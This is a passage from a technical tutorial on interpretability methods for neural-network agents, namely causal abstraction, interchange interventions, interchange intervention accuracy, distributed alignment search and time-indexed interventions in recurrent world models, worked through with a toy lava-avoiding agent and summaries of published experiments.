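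For networks, researchers commonly allow every input, along with interchange interventions, which set a hidden cell to any value that some input produces there. The lava example has eight possible base inputs and eight possible source inputs, so there are 64 ways to copy $D$ from one run into another. Geiger, Lu and colleagues proved that an explanation with one intermediate variable is a constructive abstraction of the network if the network gives the predicted output for every pair of base and source inputs. A network that processes images or sentences has far too many pairs to test them all, so experimenters use a sample.

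### Features spread over several units

Constructive abstraction assigns whole units to variables, but trained networks often spread a variable over units that also carry other information. A small change to the first lava network produces this problem. Replace its hidden units with

$$m_1 = h_1 + h_2, \qquad m_2 = h_2 - h_1$$

and let $u = \text{ReLU}(m_1 - 1)$ and $w = \text{ReLU}(-m_2)$. The agent acts exactly as before. Since $h_1$ carries $D$ and $h_2$ carries $K$, the new units take these values:

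| $D$ | $K$ | $m_1$ | $m_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Neither unit can represent $D$ alone, because $m_1 = 1$ and $m_2 = 0$ each occur with both values of $D$. Using both units also fails, because together they encode $K$ as well as $D$. Copying them from another run would therefore also copy that run's side path, as in the stored-choice network.

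We can fix this by changing variables before looking for cells. The quantity $(m_1 - m_2)/2$ equals $D$, and $(m_1 + m_2)/2$ equals $K$. This change rotates the plane of the two activations by 45 degrees and rescales it. We can now set the first quantity to 0 and leave the second unchanged. With lava, no suit and an open side path, this moves the units from $(2, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, and the agent walks forward, as it should when $D = 0$.

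Geiger and colleagues call such a change of variables a bijective translation. It loses no information, because we can recover the old values from the new ones. But it requires a broader notion of intervention than the hard intervention, which sets a unit to a constant. Here the new values of $m_1$ and $m_2$ depend on what they would otherwise have been, because the intervention has to preserve the information about the side path. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow interventionals, which are operations that build a new mechanism out of the old one.

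To isolate separate features, a collection of such operations must behave like hard interventions in two respects. Setting two different features must give the same result in either order, and setting one feature twice must have the same effect as making only the second setting. The operations on $D$ and $K$ above satisfy both conditions.

### What it takes to implement a computation

Philosophers have long asked what makes it true that a physical system carries out a particular computation, and the relation between an explanation and a network is a case of this question. An early answer required only a mapping from the system's states to the computation's states under which each step of the system matches a step of the computation. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that this requirement is trivially easy to satisfy. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of physical states.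 If we label one of them "lava, no suit, side path open", the next "$D = 1$" and the next "detour", then by this standard the rock has gone through a run of the death explanation. If nothing restricts the labels, the rock also carries out any other computation we choose.

David Chalmers replied that the states of a computation have components. Each component needs its own part of the physical system, and the causal relations among these parts must match those in the computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses causal abstraction to make this reply precise. On this account, a system implements a computation if the computation is a constructive abstraction of the system after some admissible translation of its variables. The labels on the rock fail this test because they describe a single history, whereas an implementation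 must also give the right results for the other seven inputs and for changes to $D$.

Allowing translations matters in practice. In one task from psychology, the subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. An obvious procedure is to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the two answers. Researchers trained a network on this task but could not find groups of units that played the roles of the two intermediate answers until they rotated the activations of a hidden layer.

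Rotations may not always be enough. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that use a vector's direction to store a symbol and the vector's length to store the symbol's position in a sequence. They know of no comparable case in a pretrained large language model.

Looser translations make implementation easier to claim. The same paper describes a hypothetical circuit for the two-pairs task that stores whether the first pair matches and what the final answer is. It never stores whether the second pair matches, but the two stored bits determine this, so under a suitable translation the circuit implements the procedure that compares each pair. Changing only the first comparison in the translated circuit requires fixing one stored bit and rewriting the rule for the other. The paper also discusses a 2025 proof that, with no limits on translation, nearly every network implements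 every algorithm for its task.

They accept this broad notion of implementation but deny that every implementation makes a good explanation. An experimenter could use even an odd translation to work out how to control the network in the explanation's terms. But we have usually seen an agent in only a few situations, and we want to know what it will do in others or after more training. A translation fitted to the known cases may be useless for predicting that.

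This seems right, and it gives another reason to prefer the first lava network's alignment to the second's. Suppose the agent later meets deep pits, which we didn't use to find the alignment. If $h_1$ also becomes 1 in front of a pit, the death explanation has correctly predicted something new. In a network like the second, the pit would presumably have its own unit, and we would have to rewrite $\pi_D$ to include it.

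If $h_1$ is a *prediction* of death, it must also be possible for it to be wrong. Geiger, Harding and Icard use three conditions for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state can misrepresent. The unit $h_1$ appears to satisfy all three. If an experimenter sets it to 0 in front of deadly lava, the agent walks in as though the tile were safe.

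Errors that arise without an experimenter are harder to classify. Suppose $h_1$ stays at 0 for an unusually dark kind of lava, and the agent steps in and dies. A causal model whose middle variable means "death in lava of the usual colour" fits this network perfectly, and under that model $h_1$ had the correct value. Strictly, the network implements that model and not the simpler one, under which the agent wrongly predicted survival. To say that the agent made a mistake, we have to prefer the simpler model even though it fits slightly less well, perhaps because it is a better guide to what the agent will do elsewhere.

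## Running interchange interventions step by step

An interchange intervention needs an explanation, an alignment and two inputs. The base is the input on which we run the agent, and the source is the input that supplies the copied value. Many researchers call the operation activation patching, and call the two runs clean and corrupted, or recipient and donor. To test whether part of a network plays the role of a variable, a researcher takes these steps:

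1. Choose a base and a source.
2. Run the network on the source and store the activations at the site, which is the part aligned with the variable.
3. Run the network on the base. When the computation reaches the site, overwrite its activations with the stored ones and let the network compute the rest from there.
4. Read the action.
5. Make the same swap in the explanation: work out the variable's value for the source, put it into the base run and compute the action.
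6. Compare the two actions.

We use the first lava network as an example. Its hidden units are $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(L - S)$, which we aligned with predicted death, and $h_2 = K$, which represents the side path. The base input is a clear tile with the side path open, and the source input is lava with no suit and no side path.

| | Base run | Source run | Base run with $h_1$ copied |
|---|---|---|---|
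| Inputs $L, S, K$ | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| $h_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $u$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $w$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Network's action | forward | stop | detour |
| $D$ in the explanation | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Action in the explanation | forward | stop | detour |

After the swap, the agent takes the side path around an empty tile. If the explanation is correct, an agent that predicts death and has a way round should do this. Neither run produces a detour by itself, so the network must have combined the prediction from one run with the side path from the other. Only 6 of the 64 possible pairs have this property.

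We can also reverse the roles and copy $h_1$ from the clear tile into the run with lava and no side path. $D$ then becomes 0, and the agent should go forward. A site that held the finished choice would pass this second test, because the choice on the clear tile is also "forward", but it would fail the first test by making the agent stop. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore counts two inputs as interchangeable only if the swap succeeds in both directions.

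### Why the values come from another run

We could also set $h_1$ to a number of our choosing. The Stanford AI Lab lists several such interventions from the literature, including setting activations to zero and adding random perturbations. But the explanation may not predict anything for the value we choose, as when we set $h_1$ to 3 in the previous section. Even zero isn't neutral, because in this network it means that going forward is safe. If the network stored $1 - h_1$ instead, zero would mean that going forward is deadly.

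A copied value doesn't have this problem. We know that it came from a run with lava and no suit, so the explanation assigns it $D = 1$, whatever the number is. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) justify using such values on the grounds that the input and the high-level model together determine what they mean. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues build the map $\pi_D$ the same way, by running each input, recording the activations at the site, and labeling them with the value that the explanation gives to $D$.

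Copied values also stay within the range that the rest of the network normally receives, which is partly why *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends them over random noise. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", a source prompt about the Colosseum supplies a definite alternative answer, Rome, which noise does not.

However, a swap can still put the network as a whole into a state that no input produces. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. A network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden units are $0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2$ and $0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$. It answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1, which is correct for all four input pairs. The explanation being tested is that the first unit carries $x_1$ and the second carries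 $x_2$.

The next intervention uses the base $(0, 1)$ and copies the first unit from the source $(1, 0)$. Under the explanation, both variables are now 1, so the answer should be "true". But the units hold 0.45 and 0.5, which sum to 0.95, so the network answers "false". No ordinary input gives this pair of values. When both inputs are 1, the units hold 0.5 and 0.55, because each unit also responds slightly to the other input.

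The explanation was about what each unit carries, and the swap showed that each carries something else as well. This counts against the explanation even if the network will never be in such a state and the explanation is good enough for every situation it will meet. Of the 32 possible swaps in this network, 16 for each unit, 6 give the wrong answer.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the explanation give the same output. The small network above scores 26/32, or 81.25%. For one variable and a set $X$ of inputs,

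$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2} \sum_{b \in X} \sum_{s \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[A_{\mathcal{L}}(b, s) = A_{\mathcal{H}}(b, s)\big]$$

Here $A_{\mathcal{L}}(b, s)$ is the network's action on base $b$ after we copy the site's value from source $s$, and $A_{\mathcal{H}}(b, s)$ is the action in the explanation after the same swap. The bracket equals 1 if the two actions agree and 0 if not.

The table gives the score of the death explanation at four sites, over all 64 pairs in the lava example. The first two sites are in the first lava network. The lava detector is $g_1 = L$ in the second network. For the unused site, we add a third hidden unit to the first network, $h_3 = \text{ReLU}(L - S)$, with no outgoing connections.

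| Site | What the copied value changes | When the swap fails | Correct swaps | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ (predicted death) | $D$ | never | 64/64 | 100% |
| $u$ and $w$ (finished choice) | the whole action | source is deadly and the side paths differ | 56/64 | 87.5% |
| $g_1$ (lava detector) | $L$ | source has lava and the suits differ | 48/64 | 75% |
| $h_3$ (unused) | nothing | only one of the two inputs is deadly | 40/64 | 62.5% |

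Swapping in the source's finished choice also carries over the effect of the source's side path. This makes no difference for the six safe sources, because the agent should go forward after all of those swaps. With each of the two deadly sources, the agent does the wrong thing on the four bases whose side path differs from the source's. It either stops when it should take the detour or takes the detour when it should stop, for a total of 8 failures.

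The lava detector fails in two ways. In 8 pairs, the source has lava and a suit but the base has no suit. Under the explanation, $D = 0$ and the agent should go forward, but the network receives "lava" from the source and "no suit" from the base, so the agent turns aside or stops. In another 8 pairs, the source has lava and no suit but the base has a suit, and the agent walks forward when it should not.

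The most surprising score is the 62.5% for the unused unit, $h_3$. It equals $D$ on every input, so a probe would decode predicted death from it perfectly, yet copying it never affects the action. It still scores 62.5% because the explanation predicts no change in the 40 of 64 swaps where both inputs have the same value of $D$ ($6 \times 6$ safe pairs and $2 \times 2$ deadly ones). A raw score of 62.5% is therefore no evidence for the explanation here, which is why researchers also use corrected scores and scores restricted to informative swaps.

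Eight of the 64 pairs use the same input as base and source. These swaps should leave the run unchanged, so a failure means either that the explanation gets the ordinary behaviour wrong or that the experiment has a bug. Geiger and colleagues note that IIA on these pairs alone equals ordinary accuracy.

When researchers test only a sample of pairs, the score depends on the intervention distribution, the rule they use to draw bases, sources and sites. If half of the sampled inputs were deadly instead of a quarter, the unused unit would score 50%, even with no change to the network.

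### Several sources and recursive swaps

A swap can also take different variables from different sources. In the first lava network, we could copy $h_1$ from one source and $h_2$ from another while running a third input as the base. If the first source is deadly and the second has an open side path, the agent should take the detour.

The base should not affect this result, because in the explanation the action depends only on $D$ and $K$, and we have now set both. If changing the base changes the action, some information about the situation reaches the action by a route the explanation leaves out. Swapping only one variable can miss this, because the base still supplies the other.

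In a recursive swap, the copied value comes from a run in which we have already intervened. This can show which route an effect takes through the network. We again use the clear tile with an open side path, copy $h_1 = 1$ from a deadly source, and record the resulting value of $u$, which is 1. Then we run the clear tile once more, leaving $h_1$ alone and setting only $u$ to the recorded value. The agent takes the detour, so here the effect of predicted death passes through $u$.

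If we do the same with the side path closed, the recorded value of $u$ is 0 and the agent walks forward in the second run. Copying $h_1$ directly does make it stop, because the effect passes through $w$ instead. Geiger and colleagues treat path patching, a common technique for tracing effects along particular connections, as a recursive interchange intervention. The technique could also test a chain of explanations, for example that predicted death changes the agent's action only by lowering the estimated value of going forward.

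### Swapping a direction instead of a unit

All of these swaps copy whole units, which doesn't work in the mixed lava network from the previous section, whose hidden units are $m_1 = h_1 + h_2$ and $m_2 = h_2 - h_1$. Copying $m_1$ alone gives an IIA of 47/64, about 73%, if we count the one swap that makes both $u$ and $w$ equal to 1 as a failure. Copying $m_2$ alone gives the same score, and copying both gives 56/64. A researcher who tried only whole units would conclude that the death explanation is partly wrong, although the explanation is an exact abstraction of this network after a rotation.

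A distributed interchange intervention copies only the part of the activations that lies in a chosen subspace. Let $\mathbf{h}_b$ and $\mathbf{h}_s$ be the activations at the site in the base and source runs, and let $P$ be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The new activations are

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h}_b + PP^\top(\mathbf{h}_s - \mathbf{h}_b)$$

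The matrix $PP^\top$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the subspace. Equivalently, we can rotate the activations so that the subspace lines up with some of the axes, copy the values on those axes, and rotate back.

In the mixed network, $D$ lies along the direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. With the same pair as in the first example, the base, a clear tile with an open side path, gives $(m_1, m_2) = (1, 1)$, and the source, deadly lava without a side path, gives $(1, -1)$. The difference is $(0, -2)$, and its projection onto the direction of $D$ is $(1, -1)$. Adding this projection to the base activations gives $(2, 0)$, so $u = 1$ and $w = 0$, and the agent takes the detour, as it should. Copying $m_1$ alone would have left it going forward, and copying $m_2$ alone or both units would have made it stop. Over all 64 pairs, the distributed swap scores 100%.

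### Distributed alignment search

We knew the right direction because we built the network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find it in networks that nobody designed by hand. DAS starts from an arbitrary rotation and improves it by gradient descent. For each training pair, it performs the distributed swap and checks how much probability the network then gives to the action that the explanation predicts. The training loss is

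$$\text{Loss}(P) = -\sum_{(b, s)} \log p_P\big(A_{\mathcal{H}}(b, s) \mid b, s\big)$$

where $p_P$ is the network's distribution over actions after the swap. The loss is low when the network gives the predicted actions high probability. The weights of the network and the explanation both stay fixed, so only the subspace changes.

The researcher must still choose the layer and the number of dimensions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) partly removes the need to choose the number of dimensions with Boundless DAS, which gives each rotated dimension a weight between 0 and 1 and learns how many to include.

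Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on the previous section's task with two pairs of objects. In a network with 16 units per layer, DAS found subspaces for the two intermediate comparisons with an IIA of 100% in the first layer. A search over groups of neighbouring units reached only 60%. By the third layer, DAS did no better than chance, presumably because that layer contained little besides the final answer.

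They also trained a second rotation inside the subspace found by the first, to see whether that subspace could be split into simpler parts. In a language model that judged whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", the subspace split almost perfectly into one part for each word. So the subspace that had seemed to represent entailment actually recorded the two words. The subspace for the comparison of two objects did not split this way. This is the same difference as between $h_1$ in the first lava network and the pair $g_1$ and $g_2$ in the second.

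Researchers can also use DAS to compare rival explanations layer by layer. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers, and tested seven explanations with different intermediate variables. Up to layer 4, subspaces for the three separate numbers scored well. Over the next layers, the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the other partial sums, but not perfectly. Only the explanation with the complete sum as its intermediate variable scored perfectly at every layer. That score doesn't count in its favour, because the complete sum already determines the output, as the finished choice does in the lava example. The explanation also doesn't specify the order of the additions.

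#### Testing on pairs that DAS has not seen

Because DAS chooses the subspace to make the swaps succeed, its score on the training pairs is inflated. Researchers should report the score on held-out pairs. Geiger, Wu and colleagues used 640,000 training pairs and 19,200 test pairs for the object task, but their main tables give the training scores, and the test curves are in an appendix.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in four-digit arithmetic problems. It trained on 1,024 pairs, used 256 more to choose between training runs, and tested on 64 new ones. Swapping the learned subspace produced the exact predicted answer in 1.6% of the new pairs for one version of the model and 12.5% for the other. Scores on the 256 selection pairs were about as low, so the search never found a good subspace.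 This counts against the carry being stored in the places searched, but the model could store it elsewhere or in a form that no linear subspace captures.

Testing on held-out pairs doesn't help if they leave out the same cases that the training pairs leave out. Suppose every pair in the lava example had the same side path in the base and the source. The finished choice gives the right action on all 32 such pairs, so DAS could select it, and new pairs of the same kind would confirm it. The test pairs should include combinations on which the rival explanations disagree.

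The loss can also favour subspaces that mislead in other ways. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found that a subspace trained with this kind of loss often changes the output more than copying the entire state does, mostly because the loss keeps rewarding larger effects.

### Choices that matter for agents

#### The action or its probability

IIA usually compares the most probable action with the predicted one. This is simple, but it hides partial effects. If copying $D$ raised the probability of a detour from 1% to 45%, the agent would still go forward and the swap would count as a failure, even though the site clearly matters.

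The usual alternative to accuracy is to measure the change in log odds (the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$) or the difference between the network's raw scores for two actions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues that such a difference reflects the success of a swap better than accuracy. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends using several measures, including at least one continuous one. I think tests of explanations for decisions need both accuracy and a continuous measure. The explanation predicts an action, so the test should check whether the agent takes it, and the log odds then show how close the agent came when it did not.

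Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, which proposes a move after a single pass over the board. In positions with one winning line, they replaced the activations for one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position. Replacing the layer 10 activations for the square where the player's second move in that line would land reduced the log odds of the best move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the less relevant squares averaged 0.55. The experiment shows that these activations matter for the move, but it is a weaker test than IIA because the researchers did not use a causal model to predict which move the network would choose instead.

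#### Shared randomness

Many agents use random sampling. In Dreamer, the agent samples the code $z_t$ from probabilities that the encoder outputs, and it may also sample its action. Suppose an agent goes forward with probability 0.7 and otherwise takes the detour. Two independent runs on the same input would then produce different actions 42% of the time, even without an intervention.

The remedy is to use the same random numbers in the runs being compared. In *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) studied a world model of two moving objects and used the same observation noise in the original and altered histories. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) studied robot controllers that generate movements from random noise. It kept the noise fixed within each comparison and repeated the comparison with eight seeds, so that the result didn't depend on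 a single draw.

#### Sources that differ in one respect

If the source is a completely different situation from the base, most activations differ, and it is hard to tell from a large effect which difference caused it. Changing one thing at a time is more informative, though the most obvious change is not always the most useful.

In the base input, there is lava ahead, the agent has no suit, and a side path is open, so the agent takes the detour. If the source input is the same scene without the lava, the agent goes forward whether the swapped-in value comes from predicted death, the lava detector or the finished choice, so this swap can't tell them apart. A source that keeps the lava but adds a suit distinguishes the lava detector from the other two, and one that keeps the lava but closes the side path distinguishes the finished choice.

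The robot experiments used the same idea. A robot sees an apple and a banana and receives an instruction to pick up one of them. The copied activations might carry the layout of the scene, the identity of the requested object, or the location to reach for. Three kinds of source give each possibility its own pattern of effects on where the arm goes:

| Copied information | Source requests other object, in the same place | Source requests other object, in the other place | Source requests same object, in the other place |
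|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | changes | stays | changes |
| Requested object | changes | changes | stays |
| Target location | stays | changes | changes |

The output was a path through space instead of a discrete action, so the experimenters measured how far each swap moved the arm's path towards the path for the other object, from 0 (no shift) to 1 (all the way). They copied the signals that pass from the vision and language part of the controller to the part that produces movement. The results matched the pattern for target location. With the first kind of source, the shift never exceeded 0.022. With the other two, copying the signals at a single layer produced an average shift of more than 0.5 in one of the controllers.

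The same pattern would appear if the signals carried the layout and the requested object separately and the movement part combined them, just as copying $g_1$ and $g_2$ together has the same effect as copying $D$. To test this, the experimenters also copied the activations for the image, the noun and the text separately at those layers. With the first kind of source, the shift stayed at or below 0.05, which counts against this alternative.

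In richer environments, researchers can search for suitable sources automatically. Jenner and colleagues made many small random changes to each chess position and kept those that greatly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network. In a similar search, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) required the log odds of the correct move to fall by at least 1.0 in the main network and by less than 0.2 in a comparison network. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) also required the original best move to remain legal, so that its probability remained meaningful. With such filters, the results apply only to the selected positions. Jenner and colleagues kept 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles, and they do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

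It also helps to include sources in which the variable of interest stays the same and everything else changes. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. They replaced the values of 11 channels, or grids of activations, that seemed to track the cheese with values from other mazes. When the cheese was somewhere else in the source maze, the most probable action at a key junction changed in 40% of cases. When it was in the same place, the action still changed in 11%, so the channels carry some other information that affects the action. The 40% is not an IIA, because the agent should sometimes take the same turn to reach cheese in a new place, and the experiment did not count how often.

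The robot experiments used swaps only at the start of each episode, when the robot was in the same position in both runs and could see both objects. Later in an episode, the agent's earlier actions have changed what it sees, so matched pairs are much harder to build.

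## Interventions in agents that act over many time steps

The lava agent has so far made one decision from one input. Most agents act over many steps, and a swap at one step can affect later ones in two ways. A recurrent network carries part of its state from one step to the next, so the swap may stay in memory. The action also changes what the agent sees next, so the swap may keep affecting the agent through the environment even after it has left the network.

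### Variables with a time index

An explanation of a whole run needs a copy of each variable for every step: $L_t$, $S_t$, $K_t$, $D_t$ and $A_t$. The mechanisms within a step stay the same, but others link the steps. The agent's position depends on its previous position and action, and determines whether lava or a side path comes next. These linking mechanisms belong to the environment, but the explanation can't predict a path without them.

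The alignment must also be indexed by time, with a site and a map for each $D_t$. The site may be the same at every step, but this is a further claim that an experiment can refute.

The software also has to apply the intervention at the right step. Researchers usually overwrite activations with hooks, small functions that run whenever the network calls a given component. A recurrent network calls the same component at every step, so an ordinary hook would overwrite that component's activation every time. The library described in *pyvene* (2024) therefore tracks the step for each hook and overwrites the activation only at the step the researcher chose.

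### One-step and held swaps

A one-step swap sets a variable at a single step, while a held swap keeps setting it at later steps. Suppose the lava agent is in a corridor of clear tiles with no side paths, three moves from its goal. In a one-step swap at step 1, we copy $h_1 = 1$ from a run with deadly lava, and the agent stops. At step 2 it still sees a clear tile and the network computes $h_1 = 0$, so the agent walks on and reaches the goal one step late.

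This result agrees with the explanation, because the swap replaced the mechanism for $D_1$ but left the one for $D_2$ unchanged, and that mechanism gives 0 for a clear tile. A researcher who expected the agent to stay where it was would wrongly count the result as a failure, and one who checked only whether the agent reached the goal would find no effect.

The step after the swap can also separate two explanations that otherwise agree. Suppose a rival explanation is that the agent keeps its old value of $D$ after a stop and computes a new one only after it has moved. If nothing in the environment changes while the agent stands still, both explanations predict the same action in every ordinary run. In the corridor, they predict these paths:

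| Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap, either explanation | forward | forward | forward (goal) | |
| $D = 1$ at step 1 only, new value every step | stop | forward | forward | forward (goal) |
| $D = 1$ at step 1 only, old value kept after a stop | stop | stop | stop | stop |
| $D$ held at 1, either explanation | stop | stop | stop | stop |

The action at step 1 doesn't distinguish them, and neither does the held swap. Only the path after a one-step swap does.

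Trained networks also differ in whether they carry a count forward or recompute it at each step. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained networks to read a row of tokens and then produce the same number of response tokens. When the response tokens were distinct from the tokens being read, recurrent networks learned to keep a running count that rose during reading and fell during the response. Shallow transformers did not keep a count and worked out the answer from the earlier tokens at every step.

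#### Transient effects

A variable can be important even if the effect of changing it fades. *Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects* (Steele, Weinberger and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated tumour that grows towards a fixed size. A treatment on day 10 removes 60% of the tumour, which then follows the same growth curve as it would have without treatment, but ten days behind. The measured effect of the treatment therefore depends on when one measures it.

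Steele and colleagues say that such a treatment has no effect on the dynamics, because an untreated tumour with a different start could have followed the same course. Changing a growth parameter, however, can produce courses that the original system could not. The one-step swap in the corridor is like the treatment because, from step 2 on, the agent behaves like an untouched agent that set out one step later. The held swap disables the mechanism for $D$ while it lasts, and the agent stands in front of a clear tile indefinitely, which the untouched agent never does.

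Everyday explanations, such as "If it predicted death, it would stop", usually don't specify when or for how long. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that time can be left out for linear processes that settle to constant values, if every intervention holds its variable at one value throughout. A model of the settled values alone is then an exact transformation of the full process. For example, if $x_{t+1} = x_t/2 + 1$, then $x$ settles at 2. Setting it to 10 once gives 10, 6, 4, 3 and so on, back towards 2, so the settled value changes only if $x$ is held at 10.

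The same distinction applies to the lava agent, although it is not a linear process. A held swap is the natural test of a claim about what the agent would do if it kept predicting death, while a one-step swap tests a claim about a particular moment.

A held swap can use a value that changes over time. *From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (2016) defines interventions that force a variable along any chosen course over time, with a constant as a special case. In a network, we could freeze one copied value or replay the source's values step by step. If the source agent meets deadly lava at its third step, replaying $D$ in the agent in the clear corridor sets it to 0, 0, 1, so that agent takes two steps and stops just short of its goal.

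#### The next action or the whole path

Scoring only the next action tests whether $D_t$ affects $A_t$. Scoring the whole path also tests the mechanisms that link the steps, but it is a much stricter standard. If the network and the explanation agreed at each step with probability 0.95, independently, they would agree on all ten steps of a ten-step path only about 60% of the time.

Grant and colleagues applied the strict standard to their counting networks. They copied the count at one step, using a subspace found with DAS, and let the network finish. If a 7 from the source replaced a count of 3, the network had to produce exactly seven more response tokens and then end the sequence. One wrong token failed the trial. The swaps failed more often when the counts were large or far apart, so the networks' count was less exact than the whole number in the explanation. *Recurrent Neural Networks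 Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) likewise required the whole output sequence to match after a swap in a network's final state.

An agent's path also depends on what it sees after the swap. If we replay the observations from the original run, the agent that stopped at step 1 will see the next tile as though it had moved. Such a replay can show which effects of the swap persist in the agent's memory, but we have to let the environment respond to the new action to get a path the agent could take.

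### Observed and imagined states

In an agent with a world model, a swap can change either the state that the network infers from an observation or a state in an imagined rollout. In Dreamer, a swap during play changes the latent state that the actor receives, so it can change the action. The next observation may then correct the latent state, as in the corridor. A rollout receives no observations, so the change lasts as long as the model's dynamics preserve it. A swap in a rollout can change the next action of an agent that plans at decision time, but not that of a standard Dreamer agent, which performs no rollouts during play.

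### A small change that redirects a rollout

Liu and Chen asked how small a one-time change to the state can be and still lead a rollout to a different future. Their recurrent world model has a 192-dimensional state and predicts the motion of two discs that can collide. They request a change to one disc's horizontal or vertical velocity at step 7.

To find a suitable subspace, they gave the model the real observation at step 7 and then an edited one, and recorded the difference between the two resulting states. They did this for 1,024 cases and kept the few directions that accounted for most of the differences. They also fitted a linear map with a constant term to calculate how far to move along each direction, given the discs' positions and velocities and the requested change. In the test, they added the resulting vector to the state once, then ran the model for 12 steps without observations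 or further edits.

One or two dimensions were not enough. Four was the smallest number they tested that met their criteria, which covered the changed velocity and everything that should have stayed the same. They repeated the procedure on three newly trained copies of the model. The copies met all the criteria in 0.867, 1.000 and 0.711 of cases when no collision lay ahead, and in 0.914, 0.922 and 0.973 when one did. The 0.711 fell short of their standard, but they had required only two of the three copies to pass. Random vectors of the same length failed in all three copies.

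The vector comes from a fitted map instead of a source run, so this is not strictly an interchange intervention. Liu and Chen also tried an interchange intervention, in which they took the difference between the edited and original runs and kept only the part in the subspace. This is the distributed swap from the previous section, and four was again the smallest number of dimensions that passed.

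The method did not work for every variable. When the edit shifted a disc's position instead of its velocity, the rollout passed the basic accuracy test, but so did rollouts with a random vector or no edit. That test therefore provided no evidence that the edit had done anything specific.

### Where the change goes

It would be natural to conclude that the model stores velocity in those four dimensions. In *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu followed the change after it entered and found that it left them almost at once. Let $\delta_k$ be the difference between the patched and the unpatched state after $k$ steps, and let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the original subspace. The share of the change that remains there is

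$$\frac{\|UU^\top \delta_k\|^2}{\|\delta_k\|^2}$$

This share starts at 1. For comparison, a random four-dimensional subspace of a 192-dimensional space would contain about 2% of a change on average.

They also worked out where the original directions should go. At each step of the unpatched run, the Jacobian $J_k$ is the matrix that describes how a small change in the current state alters the next one. Multiplying the matrices in order gives the transported directions:

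$$U_k = J_{k-1} \cdots J_1 J_0\, U$$

These directions still span at most four dimensions, but they rotate during the run. The table gives the range across three trained copies of the model.

| Share of the change in | After 1 step | After 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| the original subspace | 0.8–13.7% | 1.4–10.6% |
| the transported subspace | 86.9–97.4% | 87.8–98.3% |

The transported change also remained effective. Chen and Liu took the unpatched state at a later step, added the change that the Jacobians predicted, and restarted the model from the resulting state. On a scale where 0 is the unpatched future and 1 is as good as the original patch, the median result ranged from 0.744 to 1.034 across nine copies and both kinds of case. They found similar behaviour in an LSTM, another type of recurrent network, although in that test they took the initial change from the edited run.

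The Jacobians describe the effects of small changes, and the patch was not always small. Chen and Liu used a single linear map, computed at the unpatched state, to predict how the full patch would alter the next eight steps. The median error was between 19% and 116% of the actual alteration. The transported subspace is therefore a good guide to where the change went, but it does not fully describe the change's effects.

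#### A fixed alignment may hold at one step only

A test can give a misleading result when a variable moves between units. Suppose two units in a small lava network, $p$ and $q$, store $D$ and $K$ and swap contents at every step. A third unit records whether the step is odd or even, so that later layers can read both correctly. At odd steps, copying $p$ copies predicted death, and the IIA over the 64 pairs is 100%. At even steps, copying $p$ copies the side path instead, and the IIA drops to 38/64, or about 59%. This is lower than the 62.5% we got from a unit with no effect on the action, even though predicted death controls the agent at every step.

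Liu and Chen did find some stability over time. The subspace and map they had fitted at step 7 also worked, unchanged, in two of the three copies each time they applied the patch at step 5, 6, 8 or 9 instead. This is consistent with the later result, which concerns where an old change has gone rather than where a new one can enter.

The difference matters when an agent acts on something it saw earlier. Suppose an agent sees lava at step 1, loses sight of it in fog, and turns aside at step 4. A researcher who finds $D$ at step 1 and swaps the same subspace at step 4 may see no effect. That would refute the claim that $D$ stays in the same subspace, but the turn could still depend on the prediction. I think the researcher should search again at step 4, or transport the original directions to it, and then test the result there on new pairs.

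### How long a correction lasts

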